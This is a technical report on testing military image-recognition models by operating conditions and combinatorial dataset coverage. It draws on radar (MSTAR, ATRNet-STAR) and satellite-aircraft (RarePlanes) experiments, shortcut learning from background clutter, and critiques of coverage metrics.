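The team attaches these values to each image as metadata, for example "snow, morning, steep". Some values come with the image, but others depend on judgement. Two people may disagree about whether a cleared runway between snow-covered fields counts as "snow", so the team needs written rules for borderline cases.

If a model works on a few measured quantities, such as temperature and pressure, testers can use those inputs as the factors. The inputs to an image model are pixels, and no single pixel represents a condition such as snow. Lanus and Freeman, in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, therefore use metadata as a surrogate for the features of the image. They also warn that testers may not know beforehand which conditions affect a model.

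No member of the integrated test team can draw up the list of factors alone. The analysts know where and when they will search, the sensor engineers know how a shallow angle affects an image, and the contractor knows where the model failed during development. The contractor also has a reason to leave those failures off the list, so it should be able to propose factors but not veto them.

The mission description may not help much. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists requirements that are too broad, too narrow, incomplete or untestable among the common difficulties in its executive summary. The guidebook covers systems that act without continuous human control, but a requirement that the aircraft detector work "worldwide, in all weather" would also be too broad. The team would have to ask the users which regions they mean.

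A specification can also be narrower than actual use. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) gives an example using an aircraft's flight envelope, the combinations of altitude and airspeed at which it may fly. The specification for a machine-learning component used at take-off stops at Mach 0.4, but in operation the component can encounter speeds up to Mach 0.5, at altitudes up to 15,000 feet. Data from the range between Mach 0.4 and Mach 0.5 are outliers for the model, even though the aircraft is allowed to fly there. A test team that copied its test levels from the specification would miss these speeds.

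### Dividing continuous quantities into levels

Viewing angle, resolution and time are continuous, so each must be divided into a limited number of levels before combinations can be counted. Wide levels can hide large differences. If "shallow" covers everything from 25° to 45° away from the vertical, a dataset with images only at 26° will appear to cover the whole range. Narrow levels may contain too few images to measure anything.

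A model that recognises vehicles in radar images can become much less accurate as the range of viewing angles widens beyond its training data. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained networks to recognise 40 types of civilian vehicle in images taken at depression angles (the radar's viewing angle below the horizontal) of 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°. Every network had the same number of training images, and Shaya tested each one at the angles missing from its training data. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°.

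A network trained only at 30° reached about 88% on other images at that angle and 30% at 60°. A single level called "30° to 60°" would have put both results in the same cell. Even 15° is probably too wide for a level in this case, but the data came in 15° steps, so they can't show how narrow the levels should be.

Spreading the same number of images over more angles didn't help in this experiment. At 15° from the nearest training angle, networks trained on one angle averaged 57.9% and those trained on three averaged 56.3%. Shaya did not test whether more angles would help if the total number of images also grew. A test team should therefore record the exact angle in the metadata as well as the level. It can then calculate how far each test image is from the nearest training image, and redraw the levels later if they prove too wide.

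The team should set the boundaries between levels before anyone sees the scores, placing them where the physics or the mission suggests a change. Otherwise somebody can move a boundary until good results in one condition hide poor results in another. Some quantities need converting first. For the aircraft detector, the height of the sun is probably more useful than the hour, because shadows at 3 p.m. are much longer in December than in June. Directions and hours also wrap around, so 359° and 1° belong in the same level.

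Merging categories carries the same risk. RarePlanes, a dataset of satellite images of aircraft, has three weather categories: clear skies, cloud cover or haze, and snow. *Gaussian Process Assisted Meta-learning for Image Classification and Object Detection Models* (2025) merged the first two into "not snow" for a study of which images to add to a training dataset. That was reasonable for a study of snow, but a tester who did the same could not tell whether a detector fails in cloud or haze.

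### How the combinations multiply

The number of combinations is the product of the number of levels in each factor. Adding resolution, with two levels, and aircraft type, with three, increases the aircraft detector's 12 combinations to 72. Ten factors with five levels each would give 5^10 combinations, or almost ten million. If the team considers only pairs of levels, such as snow with a shallow angle, the ten factors form 45 pairs with 25 combinations each, or 1,125 in all. Test teams therefore usually check whether a dataset contains every combination of a few levels, using the coverage measures in the next section.

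Some combinations cannot occur, and the team should remove them. If it added season as a factor, "snow" with "summer" would occur at almost none of the airfields on the list. Such a clash can also mean that the factors were badly chosen. "Terrain" here mixes land type with weather, and it might be better to record land type and snow cover separately.

Real collections leave many possible combinations empty. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) describes the radar images that Shaya used, which vary by scene, angle, radar band and polarisation (the orientation of the radar waves). Five scenes, four angles, two bands, four polarisations and 40 vehicle types give 6,400 combinations. If the 97,375 images Shaya used were spread evenly, each combination would have about 15. But the woodland and bare soil scenes contain only 11 of the vehicle types, so at least 1,856 combinations (29%) have no images.

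A combination of conditions with no training images can lower accuracy even if each condition is well represented on its own. In another experiment, Shaya trained networks on images taken at 15° and tested them on images taken at 60°. When no vehicle type had training images at 60°, accuracy at that angle was 22.4%. When 30 of the 40 types had training images at both angles and the other ten had them only at 15°, accuracy at 60° on those ten fell to 9.0%, and the networks mistook 89.5% of the images of those ten for one of the other 30 types. Shaya attributes this to the networks having learned to treat the look of a 60° image as a sign that the vehicle was one of the 30.

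A tester who checked one factor at a time would have found every vehicle type and both angles in those training data. Only a check of pairs would have revealed the missing combinations of type and angle. The type of object belongs on the list of factors for the same reason. If a contractor's only images of bombers came from the desert, a detector could learn that an aircraft on snow is never a bomber.

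### MSTAR and its operating conditions

The radar collection MSTAR is an early example of testing by operating condition. It is named after the Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition programme, which the US Air Force's research laboratory and the defence research agency DARPA ran in the 1990s. The images come from synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes received along an aircraft's flight path into a picture of the ground. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points with a dark shadow behind it, surrounded by echoes from grass and soil, which engineers call "clutter".

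The MSTAR programme separated standard from extended operating conditions. In the usual trial under standard conditions, a classifier trains on images of ten military vehicle types at a depression angle of 17° and must recognise the same types at 15°. The extended conditions include steeper angles, turned turrets, different versions of a vehicle and partly hidden vehicles. Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996), in *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, explained the physics of how each kind of change alters the radar image and warned that the effect can be profound.

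Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020) collected the published results in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*. The table gives the average accuracy of the methods they compared, all of which were trained at 17°.

| Trial | Vehicle types | Test angle | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, several variants of two types | 10 | 15° | 96.5% |
| Standard, one variant of those types | 10 | 15° | 99.1% |
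| Extended | 3 | 30° | 98.15% |
| Extended | 3 | 45° | 76.32% |

The averages are only roughly comparable, because each trial tested a different set of methods. The extended trials were also easier in one respect, since guessing is right 33% of the time with three types but only 10% with ten. Even so, accuracy fell by more than 20 points between 30° and 45°, and individual methods scored from 36% to 92% at 45°. A buyer could not have predicted this drop from the scores at 15° and 30° alone.

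Researchers later defined their own trials. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf counted more than 17 versions of the standard conditions and more than 33 of the extended ones, so many results could not be compared directly. A ministry that lets each bidder define "standard conditions" will have the same problem. It should write the factors and levels into the test plan before bidders report any scores.

### Shortcut learning

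By 2020, classifiers commonly scored near 99% under the standard conditions, but they could achieve much of that accuracy from the background alone. Shaya reports that Schumacher and colleagues had warned in 2004 and 2005 that classifiers could exploit the clutter shared by MSTAR's training and test images. Shaya repeated the check with a modern network. He blacked out the central 96 × 96 pixels of each 128 × 128 image in both training and testing, leaving only a 16-pixel-wide frame of ground. The network still classified 73.3% of the images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

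A network has learned a shortcut when it relies on an unintended cue that separates the classes in the data as well as the intended one does. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024) gives the well-known example of a husky and wolf classifier that learned to detect snow instead, because its data lacked huskies in snow.

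In MSTAR, the shortcut probably arose because each vehicle type had its own kind of background, which was much the same in the training and test images. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, found that the brightness of a vehicle relative to its clutter varied by type, and that the pattern was similar in both datasets. All the scenes were flat grassland, but the height, density and water content of the vegetation can change the echo. Details of how the images were collected might settle the cause, but they are not public.

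Shaya's 73.3% shows that the clutter contains information that helps identify the vehicle. A network given the whole image may not use that information, since a network given only the vehicle and the ground close to it reached 98.5%. Li and colleagues tested this more directly. They divided each image into vehicle, shadow and clutter, replaced these regions with noise in every combination, and recorded the network's score for the right answer. A region's Shapley value is the average rise in that score when the region is restored, over all the orders in which the three can be restored. Clutter accounted for between 27% and 50% of the total in eight networks. The network with the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, also relied most on clutter, so a buyer who chose by test accuracy would have picked it.

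The standard test could not have revealed the shortcut because the test images, though new, came from the same collection as the training images, and the same kinds of ground surrounded the same vehicles in both. The cue therefore raised both the training score and the test score. Any two datasets from one collection can share a flaw in this way, even if they have no images in common and a trusted agent keeps one of them secret.

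The newer ATRNet-STAR collection lets researchers test what happens when the background changes. Shaya used two of the collection's official splits. One divides the images at random, so every scene appears in both training and test data. The other puts two simple scenes in training and three cluttered ones in testing. Shaya trained separate networks on whole images, on images without the vehicle, and on images without most of the background. Random guessing would be correct 2.5% of the time.

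| Part of the image shown | Random split | Scene split, familiar scenes | Scene split, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 90.8% | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 63.3% | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 87.3% | 94.7% | 30.8% |

In new scenes, networks did better without the background than with it, which is good evidence that the background caused errors. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because accuracy on the vehicle alone also fell, from 94.7% to 30.8%. Part of that fall may still be due to the background, since the "vehicle only" square was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle took up about 45. The training data from the simple scenes were also unbalanced, with only 11 vehicle types in one of the two scenes. Another reason the 63.3% in the random split may be too high is that, as Shaya notes, images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates,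 and a random split puts some of them on both sides.

Shaya repeated the test with SARATR-X, a model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, and found the same problem. On the random split, SARATR-X scored 91.3% on whole images, against 90.8% for the first network, but it scored 67.5% on the background alone, about four points more than the first network. If two bidders offered these models, their whole-image scores would not show the difference in background accuracy.

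Shaya recommends reporting background-only and vehicle-only scores next to every accuracy figure, which takes two extra training runs. A test organisation with the contractor's training data and methods could do this itself. If it has only the finished model, it can black out parts of the test images, but a low score is then ambiguous because the model was never trained on blacked-out images. Shaya cites an earlier study in which removing the clutter cut a trained classifier's accuracy from 98% to 33%. The classifier may have relied on the clutter, or it may have failed because the altered images were unlike its training images.

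### Finding out which factors matter

Each extra factor makes a dataset more expensive to collect and label, so a test team has good reason to drop factors that make no difference. Researchers at Virginia Tech developed a method called systematic inclusion/exclusion to identify such factors. According to the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), they built it for Project Maven and first used it on restricted radar images. They then repeated the experiment on the RarePlanes dataset so that they could publish it. RarePlanes contains 14,707 labelled aircraft in real satellite images (*RarePlanes*, 2020) and a much larger synthetic part, which the experiment did not use.

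The team chose five factors: resolution, biome (the type of natural environment, such as desert), hour of day, season and the satellite's maximum viewing angle away from the vertical. They added a sixth with random values as a control. The method has five steps:

1. Build a test dataset in which every level appears about equally often.
2. For each level, build a training dataset that lacks it, and build one more that lacks nothing. Make all of them the same size.
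3. Train a model on each, with the same design and settings.
4. Test each model separately on images with the missing level and on images without it.
5. Use statistics to check whether a model does worse on a level when its training data lacked that level.

Keeping the training datasets the same size matters because a model trained without desert images might otherwise do worse simply because it had fewer images. The control factor shows how much scores change when the team removes an arbitrary group of images.

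The team trained 31 small object detectors of a type called YOLOv8 nano. They then fitted two logistic regressions, one for the five real factors and one for the control. A logistic regression estimates how the probability of a success, such as finding an aircraft, depends on other variables. Here the variables were whether the test images contained the level in question and whether the training data covered it. The slides by Lanus and colleagues give these p-values:

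| Factor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biome | 0.0002 | 0.0007 | 0.0002 |
| Hour of day | 0.0029 | 0.0011 | 0.0012 |
| Resolution | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.022 |
| Season | 0.15 | 0.038 | 0.063 |
| Viewing angle | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.37 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the factor had no effect. At the usual limit of 0.05, biome, hour of day and resolution significantly affected all three measures, season affected only recall, and viewing angle affected none. The control's p-values were 0.42, 0.90 and 0.71, all above the limit, as expected. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center lists the same significant factors without the p-values, as do Lanus and Freeman.

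The evidence is strong for biome and hour of day and weaker for the rest. With 15 comparisons, one p-value below 0.05 is quite likely by chance. A common and rather strict correction divides this limit by 15, giving 0.0033, and only biome and hour of day fall below that for every measure. Even these p-values may be too small, because the regression weighted each result by the number of test examples. This treats the examples as independent, but aircraft from the same satellite pass are not. The control does not guard against this problem, because its random values were spread over all the passes.

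A small p-value also doesn't show how much performance a model loses, which a buyer needs to know. And one factor can be a proxy for another. For example, many imaging satellites pass over every place at about the same local time, so if the metadata list the hour in universal time, "hour of day" partly reflects longitude.

This experiment is not a good reason for a test team to drop viewing angle from its own list of conditions. Leaving out one band of angles still leaves the neighbouring bands in the training data, and the model may manage by learning from those. The result covers only one small detector, one sensor type and the range of angles in RarePlanes. In Shaya's radar images, angle was one of the most important factors.

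The method also requires training many models. It needs one per level, so the aircraft detector's original three factors would require seven models, plus one trained on every level. Testing pairs of levels would require 16 more, and testing the 1,125 pairs from ten factors with five levels each would be impractical for most programmes. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center suggests leaving out several levels at once in a planned pattern. This reduces the number of models, but it can make it hard to tell which missing level made the model perform worse.

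Most of the follow-up work has been on tools. The Virginia Tech team automated the whole procedure in CODEX, its software for measuring dataset coverage. For 2025, Data Assurance for AI Test and Evaluation's *Publications* lists a paper on CODEX, one on how often each combination appears in the data, and one on face recognition datasets. The paper on frequency addresses a weakness in measuring coverage, which is that snow counts as covered whether a model was trained on one snow image or a thousand. No title on the list refers to repeating the RarePlanes experiment with another dataset or a larger model, so the experiment's ranking of factors is still based on one public study.

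### Conditions that nobody recorded

All these methods depend on the metadata. The background in the MSTAR images affected the classifiers, but sorting the images by vehicle type and angle would not have revealed this effect. Similarly, if the aircraft detector failed on wet runways and nobody had recorded whether the runways were wet, the failures would be scattered across every level of the recorded factors and would look like random errors.

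A partial remedy is to look for unusual images without first naming a condition. A program uses a trained network to compare the images, as in the search for near-duplicates, and flags those with few similar ones in the dataset. A person then has to look at the flagged images and work out what they have in common. The documentation of DataEval's *Coverage*, a software tool for checking datasets, gives the example of a dataset with plenty of cows but only one or two on beaches. An ordinary check of the metadata would miss this gap.

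Testers can also use automatic subgroup discovery to find factors they missed. They run the model on labelled images, group similar images, and list the groups with unusually high error rates. If one group consists mostly of wet runways, they can add "runway surface" to the factors and label the rest of the images for it.

Some of these groups will have high error rates only by chance. Suppose a detector errs on 10% of all images and the program forms 100 groups of 50 independent images each. Even if the groups do not differ in difficulty, two or three of them will probably have error rates of 20% or more. The testers should therefore confirm each suspected weakness on new images. The method also depends on the network that measures similarity. If that network does not detect a faint sheen on the tarmac, the program will put images of wet and dry runways in the same group.

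Neither method can find a condition that is absent from the dataset, or a shortcut that works throughout it. MSTAR's clutter caused few mistakes within MSTAR, so searching through the mistakes would reveal little. Images from a separate collection are a better check, especially if different people took them in different places.

Keeping more information than the current list of factors requires also helps. With the exact time and coordinates of each image, a team can later calculate the sun's height or look up the rainfall at the nearest weather station. If analysts report in the detector's second year that it misses aircraft after rain, the testers can sort their old images by rainfall to check.

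## Measuring how much of those conditions the datasets cover

Once a test team has recorded the conditions for every image, it can count the combinations of conditions in each dataset. It can then calculate the two measures of test adequacy that the Department of Defense suggests in paragraph 3.3.b of the manual. The first is how similar the test dataset is to the training dataset. The second is which "feature interactions" a dataset contains compared with the operational environment, such as snow with a shallow viewing angle for the aircraft detector.

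The manual requires the independent test dataset to take account of familiar kinds of examples and to add new ones. Comparing it with the training dataset is therefore probably most useful for sorting the test images into these two groups, so that the team can score the model on each group separately.

Testers can calculate both measures with methods from combinatorial testing, which software engineers developed to find faults in ordinary programs.

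### From software tests to datasets

A program with 20 on/off settings has 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible configurations, which is too many to test, but most faults involve only a few settings at once. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021), in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*, a draft white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cite a series of studies in which one or two settings caused most failures and progressively fewer involved three or more. *Optimal shortening of uniform covering arrays* cites evidence that testing every combination of six settings was enough to detect all the known errors in a collection of programs. A tester can therefore choose a fairly small set of tests that includes every pair of values, or every triple, at least once.

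The usual measures of how thoroughly software has been tested do not suit trained models. Testers of ordinary software check which lines and branches of the code their tests have run, because a test cannot expose a fault in a line it never runs. An image model performs much the same arithmetic on every image, so one photograph of an empty field may run nearly all of its code. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* (Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, 2024) points out that testers can therefore cover all the code and still learn little about how the model responds to rare inputs. It gives the example of an accident in which a camera failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky. White trucks and bright skies are each common, but a dataset could contain many of both without including a white truck against a bright sky.

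Researchers at Virginia Tech and NIST therefore began to count combinations in the data. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) defined a measure that compares the combinations in two datasets, and proposed using it to predict how a model trained on one would perform on the other. According to NIST, staff of the Pentagon's operational test office took part in a workshop on these methods in September 2024. The office issued the manual three months later, and their participation may explain its vocabulary.

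The studies of software faults counted mistakes in code that people had written, so they don't show how many conditions usually combine to make a trained model fail. Most work on models starts with pairs of conditions because pairs are easy to count.

### Coverage of the aircraft detector's data

Combinatorial coverage is the share of all possible interactions of a given size that a dataset contains:

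CC_t(D) = |D_t| / |U_t|

Here *t* is the number of factors in each interaction, so *t* = 2 for pairs. D_t is the set of interactions that appear in dataset D, and U_t is the set of all interactions that could appear. The team leaves impossible combinations out of U_t. The vertical bars mean the number of interactions in a set.

The aircraft detector's original three factors form 16 pairs of values: 3 × 2 = 6 for terrain and time, 6 for terrain and angle, and 4 for time and angle.

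| Factors | Possible pairs | In training data | In independent test data | In test data but not training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain and time | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Terrain and angle | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Time and angle | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 12 | 11 | 3 |

The training data cover 12 of the 16 pairs, or 75%, and the independent test data cover 11, or 69%. Set difference coverage compares the two datasets directly. For test data T and training data D, it is the share of the test data's interactions that are missing from the training data:

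|T_t minus D_t| / |T_t|

Three of the test data's 11 pairs are missing from the training data (snow in the morning, snow in the afternoon and snow at a steep angle), so the result is 3/11, or 27%. A result of 0% would mean that none of the test data's pairs are new, and 100% would mean that all of them are. Swapping the datasets changes the result to 4/12, or 33%, because four of the training data's 12 pairs, all involving desert, are missing from the test data.

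Together the two datasets contain 15 of the 16 pairs. The missing pair is snow at a shallow angle, so the team now knows which images to look for. It could not have learned this from the coverage percentages alone. A dataset with no desert images and one with no snow images can both cover 75% of the pairs, but the difference would matter a great deal to a commander planning a winter operation.

The total can also be high when one group of factors is poorly covered. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker give the example of a test set for a program with four on-off settings. It covers 19 of the 24 possible pairs of values, or 79%, but only half of those for one pair of settings. They therefore recommend looking at the least-covered group of factors as well as the total. For the detector's independent test data, that group is terrain and angle, with 3 of 6 combinations covered.

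Coverage usually falls as the interactions get larger. The detector's training data contain 86% of the single levels, 75% of the pairs and 67% of the triples, and the independent test data contain 86%, 69% and 50%. A contractor who reports "86% coverage" without giving the size of the interactions may have counted only single levels.

The calculation needs metadata from both datasets but not the model itself. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) argue that this helps a government that has bought a model without the right to inspect its workings. But the government still needs the contractor's metadata, so data rights are still an issue.

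### Aircraft in Northern and Southern California

The first experiment with set difference coverage used satellite images of California. In *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments*, Cody, Adams and colleagues (2020) describe a classifier that decides whether an image contains an aircraft. They trained it on about 22,000 images from Southern California and tested it on about 10,000 from Northern California. Its accuracy on the northern images was about 93%, below the target of 98%.

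The images had no metadata about terrain or season, so the researchers calculated 12 factors from the pixels. These were the average and variance of red, green, blue, hue, saturation and brightness. They divided each factor into three levels and counted the pairs that combined a level with the correct answer, "plane" or "no plane". There were 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 possible pairs.

The southern images contained 60 of the 72 pairs (83%) and the northern images 67 (93%), although there were fewer than half as many northern images. The northern images included 59 of the 60 southern pairs (98%), while the southern images included 59 of the 67 northern pairs (88%). Lanus and colleagues report that performance dropped when a model moved from south to north but not from north to south, as these figures would suggest.

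All eight missing pairs involved images with aircraft. In four, the images had low average brightness or colour values, and in the other four, the brightness or colours varied strongly. The southern images included dark scenes, but none of these contained an aircraft. A tester who checked the colours without the labels would have missed this gap.

The experiment shows that measuring coverage can reveal a difference between datasets that counting images would miss. It is weak evidence that coverage predicts performance, because it compares only two datasets, and even a meaningless measure would have had a good chance of ranking them correctly. The colour factors are also hard to turn into instructions for a mission. "Avoid images with high variance in red" would not help an analyst much, and the team would still have to look at the images to learn whether the cause was snow, shadows or painted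 concrete.

### Rotated digits

Cody, Lanus and colleagues ran a larger test on MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits. They trained a neural network on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on upright digits and on 10,000 images at each of six angles of rotation. They used four factors:

- the digit itself
- whether it belongs to the group 0, 6, 8 and 9, which contain a closed loop
- the average darkness of the image, in four levels
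- its position on a map with 25 regions, which places similar-looking images close together

The map came from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. An image counted as "covered" if each of its six pairs of levels also appeared in the upright images.

| Rotation | Accuracy | Upright images' pairs missing from rotated images | Rotated images' pairs missing from upright images | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
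|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 0% | 0% | | |
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 6% | 5% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 20% | 25% | 7% | 24% | 9% |
| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% | 21% | 9% |

The last two columns are the best evidence for the method. At every angle, the network did much worse on images with at least one unfamiliar pair. A test team could use the method to build a difficult test set, or to check that a contractor's good score does not come mostly from easy images.

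Accuracy fell steadily as more of the upright images' pairs were missing from the rotated images. But a tester is more likely to ask how much of the test data is new to the model, and that figure stayed between 5% and 10% while accuracy fell from 95% to 17%. A buyer who relied on that figure would have expected about the same performance at 15° and 75°.

Rotation made even the covered images much harder to classify. At 90°, the network got only 21% of them right, compared with 10% for guessing. The four factors mostly did not capture the ways rotation made the digits harder to read, so "covered" here means only that an image's recorded conditions are familiar.

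The result also depended on the autoencoder's map. Without it, the researchers found no correlation between coverage and errors, because rotation hardly affects the other three factors. They knew that rotation was the problem and could add a factor that responded to it, but a team testing a military system may not know what has changed.

Both the digit study and the California experiment included the correct answer among the factors. This works for a labelled test dataset, but analysts cannot use the same calculation on new images in the field because nobody yet knows the correct answer.

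### Choosing which images to add

Several experiments have tested whether filling a dataset's gaps works better than adding images at random. Cody, Adams and colleagues searched images from northern California for combinations of five factors that were missing from the southern California training data. They found 157 such images, added them to the training data and retrained the classifier. Accuracy on the remaining northern images rose from 93% to 97%, compared with 95% with 157 northern images chosen at random. A narrower search, which counted only combinations that included the label, found 146 images. Adding these gave 96% accuracy, compared with 95% for a random choice.

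These comparisons favour the targeted method because selecting the images also removed them from the test set. If they were the hardest of the roughly 10,000 northern images, removing them could by itself have raised the accuracy by up to about 1.5 percentage points, enough to explain the one-point advantage and much of the two-point one. A fairer experiment would have fixed the test set before choosing any images.

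On the rotated digits, training the network further on uncovered images alone brought no improvement at 60°, 75° or 90°. Mixing 50 or 100 of them into a random sample gave worse results than using the random sample alone. Cody, Lanus and colleagues suggest that the uncovered images were odd cases that distorted what the network had learned. They got better results by sampling from whole regions of the autoencoder's map that contained uncovered images. For the aircraft detector, this might mean collecting varied images of snowy airfields instead of the few strangest ones.

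The same researchers also compared a network trained on 9,000 digits rotated by 15° with one trained on 12,000 digits at 0°, 15° and 30°. On 30,000 digits at 30°, 45° and 60°, the number of uncovered images fell from 1,337 to 232, and overall accuracy rose from about 73% to 85%. But the second network had more training images, and some of them were at one of the test angles. The number of uncovered images was more informative than set difference coverage, which fell only from 7.8% to 7.0% because it counts kinds of interaction, not the images that contain them.

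Developers can also choose which images to label by looking for those that fill gaps in the dataset. In active learning, a program picks the unlabelled examples that seem most useful, people label them, and the developers retrain the model. The usual methods pick examples about which the current model is uncertain, and those may not suit the model that replaces it. This matters to a ministry that pays for labels once and expects to use them for several generations of models.

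Katragadda, Cody and colleagues (2023), in *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage*, tested whether coverage could help choose training examples. They chose examples from six small public datasets using a random forest, then reused them to train a decision tree and a support vector machine, another common type of classifier. The table gives the median result over the six datasets, on a scale from 0 for the worst method to 1 for the best.

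| Method of choosing examples | Random forest | Decision tree | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Model's uncertainty | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Average uncertainty of three models | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Missing interactions only | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Uncertainty multiplied by missing interactions | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

Choosing by missing interactions alone was worse than choosing at random for two of the three models. Multiplying the two scores gave the best results for the models that reused the labels, but the scale exaggerates the differences. In the eight cases where the new model was clearly better than the old one, the combined method beat random choice by 0.1% to 6.3%. None of the six datasets contained images, and the features were already divided into levels, so the experiment avoided two of the main difficulties of a programme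 like the aircraft detector.

### Whether coverage predicts errors

The dispute over coverage measures began with neural networks. Some researchers proposed measuring how many of a network's internal units, or combinations of them, a set of tests activates. Li, Ma, Xu and Cao objected in 2019 that most possible combinations never occur with natural inputs, and that many correspond to adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to fool the model. In their first experiments with natural inputs, coverage of internal units did not correlate with the number of errors.

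Cody, Lanus and colleagues replied that set difference coverage avoids the first problem because it compares two real datasets instead of counting against every conceivable combination. They also claimed that the digit experiment disproved the lack of correlation. The first reply is convincing, but the second isn't, because Li and his co-authors studied activity inside networks, while the digit study used properties of the images. The digit results show that coverage of the data can correlate with accuracy when the factors suit the problem, but they don't answer the earlier objection to measuring coverage inside a network.

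The method's supporters have since acknowledged that its usefulness varies a great deal between datasets. In *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, Cody and Freeman (2023) tried to reduce this variation. Metric learning transforms the data so that examples of different classes lie further apart. They applied three metric-learning methods to six public datasets, divided the transformed values into levels, and trained three types of classifier on each dataset. They then calculated the share of the training data's interactions missing from the correctly classified test examples and the share missing from the misclassified ones. They took a large difference between the two shares as a sign that coverage could anticipate errors.

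They made 18 comparisons between the transformed and original data, covering interactions of two, three and four factors. The best of the three methods for each comparison increased the difference in ten, made no significant change in five and reduced it in three, all on a dataset about varieties of rice. Picking the best method each time makes the results look better than those of a single method chosen in advance. The transformations also used the labels of all the data, including the test examples, which is leakage.

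A more basic problem with the comparison is that a small group of examples contains fewer different interactions than a large one. On the rice data, the best classifier was right on 92% of the test examples, which gave about 700 correct answers and 60 errors. Even if the errors had occurred at random, they would lack more of the training data's interactions than the correct answers would. Cody and Freeman found that the difference grew with accuracy and was close to zero for only one classifier, which was right 48% of the time and so had two groups of nearly equal size. Group size alone would produce this pattern. To rule it out, they could have compared the errors with an equally large random sample of correct answers.

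A missing interaction is a good reason to expect a model to perform poorly on it. The radar networks, for example, failed on vehicle types that were missing from their training data at a 60° depression angle. But a high coverage percentage is not evidence that a model will perform well, and no published result supports converting one into an expected accuracy. For an acquisition decision, coverage is best used to find where the test scores do not apply.

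### One image or a thousand

Another objection is that a single example counts as full coverage. Six images are enough to cover all 16 of the aircraft detector's pairs:

| Terrain | Morning image | Afternoon image |
|---|---|---|
| Desert | Steep | Shallow |
| Temperate | Shallow | Steep |
| Snow | Steep | Shallow |

This dataset has 100% coverage, but six images are too few to train or test a detector. Six tests might be enough in software testing, because if a pair of settings always makes a program crash, one test with that pair will reveal the fault. A trained model, however, learns from repetition, so one snow image among ten thousand may have no noticeable effect on it.

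Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) responded to this objection by measuring frequency coverage, which accounts for how often each interaction appears. For the aircraft detector, a simple version would replace each "yes" in the table of conditions with the number of images. The team could then report, for example, that 12 of the 16 pairs appear at least once in the training data but only 9 appear at least 200 times. The team would need a separate statistical analysis to decide how many images it needs in each condition to measure performance.

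The researchers trained several classical machine-learning algorithms on a public dataset and varied how unevenly the interactions appeared. Performance sometimes fell and sometimes rose as the data became more uneven. Standard methods for ranking the importance of features did not predict which imbalances would affect performance, and adding more data did not always remove the effect. The team calls this a pilot study, and it used one dataset and no large image model. But the results are a reason to doubt the rule that every interaction should appear equally often. In some cases, uneven training data may match equally uneven test data.

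Counting how often each condition appears in each class can also reveal a possible shortcut. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* describes a related method, combinatorial frequency differencing, which compares how often each combination appears inside and outside a class. Suppose 90% of the detector's bomber images show snow, but only 5% of its fighter images do. Plain coverage would show only that both classes appear with and without snow. The team could see from the frequencies that the detector might be using snow to recognise bombers.

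Neither kind of coverage accounts for wrong labels. If annotators missed half the aircraft in the shallow-angle images, those images would still count as covering shallow angles. DataEval's *Dataset Bias and Coverage* warns that a model can learn its annotators' habits when their mistakes vary with a condition such as time of day or object size.

### Factors, levels and the score

A coverage percentage also depends on how the team defines the conditions. If the team merged "temperate" and "snow" into "not desert", the number of possible pairs would fall from 16 to 12. The training data would contain all 12. Coverage would therefore rise from 75% to 100%, and the set difference would fall from 27% to zero, even though the contractor had added no images of snow.

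Finer levels have the opposite effect. If the team divided each viewing angle into two narrower levels, there would be 26 possible pairs. If all the training images from each original angle fell into just one of its narrower levels, they would still contain 12 pairs, and coverage would fall from 75% to 46%. Even a useless factor changes the score. If the team recorded whether each image was taken on an odd or even date, and the training data contained both kinds in every familiar condition, coverage would rise from 75% to 80%.

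A requirement for "at least 90% coverage" has no fixed meaning unless the contract also lists the factors, the levels and the size of the interactions. Two bidders' percentages are comparable only if both used the same list. The team also has to decide which combinations to exclude as impossible, and a contractor might be tempted to label a difficult one impossible.

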